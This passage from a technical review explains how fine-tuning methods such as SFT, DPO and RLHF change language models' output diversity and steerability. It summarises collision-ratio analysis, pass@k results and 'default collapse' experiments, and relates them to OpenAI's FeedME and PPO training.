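For two equally likely answers, C is 0.5. If one of them has a probability of 80%, C is 0.68. The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by that of the target distribution, so the model is too narrow if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1.

Skobelev and colleagues then ask what happens on average when many models train on separate samples from the same target. If p is the target distribution, q is a trained model's distribution and b is the difference between the models' average distribution and the target, then

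E[C(q)] − C(p) = total variance of q + ‖b‖² + 2 p · b

The first two terms can't be negative, so they always contribute to narrowness. The last term can have either sign. It is negative when the models tend to give too little probability to the target's common answers, and it can then outweigh the other two.

The variance term explains why a small dataset can narrow a model even when the data has no consistent bias. Suppose people choose heads and tails equally often, but half of the trained models choose heads 70% of the time and the other half choose tails 70% of the time. The models' average matches the human split, but each model has a C of 0.58 instead of 0.5, so each is too narrow.

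Skobelev and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on answers to three large public opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too narrow, with median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92. The fourth was close to 1, but a little fine-tuning made it worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

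A repeat of the experiment on programming problems measured the similarity of program structures instead of exact matches. Before SFT, two models wrote more varied programs than people did, and two wrote less varied ones. All four moved closer to the human level after SFT.

These results agree with the rise in diversity from Think-SFT to Instruct-SFT. They do not imply that FeedME preserved a base model's variety, because the training examples in the surveys came from thousands of people, while FeedME's training data included filtered model samples that may already have been repetitive.

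Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far diversity can be off, which holds for any pair of distributions:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

The limit is weakest when the target distribution is highly varied. For 100 equally likely stories, C(p) is 0.01. If the KL divergence is also 0.01, the theorem allows C(q) to be as high as 0.11, the same as for only nine equally likely stories. Being close to the target in overall loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has kept most of the variety.

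Other studies disagree about which stage matters. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that SFT had little effect on diversity, while Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest loss at DPO in story generation. Karouzos and colleagues also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models had more diversity among high-quality outputs. This can happen because a tuned model writes more good responses. If 2 of a base model's 16 responses are good and 14 of a tuned model's are, the tuned model has more chances to give different good responses.

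*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* finds that diversity is lost during SFT. It measures the loss with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. As SFT improved pass@1, pass@k for larger k fell, and neither RL nor training on the model's own outputs restored it.

Models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@16. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in each sample, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@16 is almost 100%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both.

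### Default collapse and lost steerability

Diversity measures usually describe a model's response to a neutral prompt, but a user may care more about whether the model can change its response when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes "default collapse", where a model nearly always takes one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, from "steerability loss", where it becomes worse at taking another perspective on request.

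Dierking and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite sides of one of six cultural values. They trained models to favor one side and tested them on 1,536 held-out questions. They ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

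Default collapse appeared with every method. Under SFT, models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions early in the first pass through the data. This was expected, since every training example gave the same side, but the models also became worse at following an explicit instruction to choose the other side. A weaker KL penalty made this worse in both RLHF and DPO.

The loss appeared later in open-ended responses. Some models that no longer chose the other side's answer could still argue for it in their own words. This ability also declined with more training.

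To find out why, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which answer matched a given perspective. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed this test, so refusal explained only a small part of the problem. They then trained the most affected Llama-3.1 models to recognize the matching answers. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their default preference. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the improvement may come from practice on that type of prompt.

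Gwern found something close to steerability lacking in text-davinci-003's poetry. Dierking and colleagues produced the same kind of loss with SFT, DPO and RLHF, so we can't tell how a model was trained from low steerability alone.

Dierking and colleagues also propose adding a penalty to the RLHF objective when the mix of perspectives in a model's responses departs from the mix the developer chose. They prove that the best solution changes how often each perspective appears but leaves the distribution of responses within each perspective the same as under ordinary RLHF. A model trained this way could express several viewpoints in the chosen proportions and still word each of them nearly the same way every time. They have tested the method in only two settings.

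### Relevance to FeedME and PPO

None of these experiments reproduces OpenAI's training, but some come closer to FeedME and others to PPO:

| Finding | Closer to | Main difference from OpenAI's training |
|---|---|---|
| Less varied summaries after RLHF than after SFT (Kirk and colleagues) | PPO | One task with short texts and a much smaller model |
| 62% loss in Think-SFT (Karouzos and colleagues) | FeedME | Reasoning data from two teachers, with no 7-out-of-7 ratings |
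| 23% loss from DPO in Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | PPO, but only in its target | A fixed set of pairs instead of new samples |
| 93% of diversity retained by RL-Zero (Karouzos and colleagues) | Neither | Verifiable rewards, no KL penalty and no SFT |
| Diversity moves towards that of the SFT data (Skobelev and colleagues) | FeedME | Human answers instead of filtered model samples |
| Steerability loss under SFT and RLHF (Dierking and colleagues) | FeedME and PPO respectively | One-sided data and a choice between two fixed answers |

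Dierking and colleagues could calculate the expected reward exactly because their RLHF runs had only two possible answers. The model never had to discover good responses by sampling, as it does in PPO. The summarization experiment is therefore the most direct evidence here that PPO against a learned reward model reduces diversity in free text.

The nearest parallel to repeated FeedME is self-improvement, in which a model trains on selected samples of its own output. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that diversity also collapses when self-improvement uses SFT. But reasoning research usually selects samples by whether the answer is correct, whereas OpenAI's labelers judged overall quality and could favor one style among many acceptable responses.
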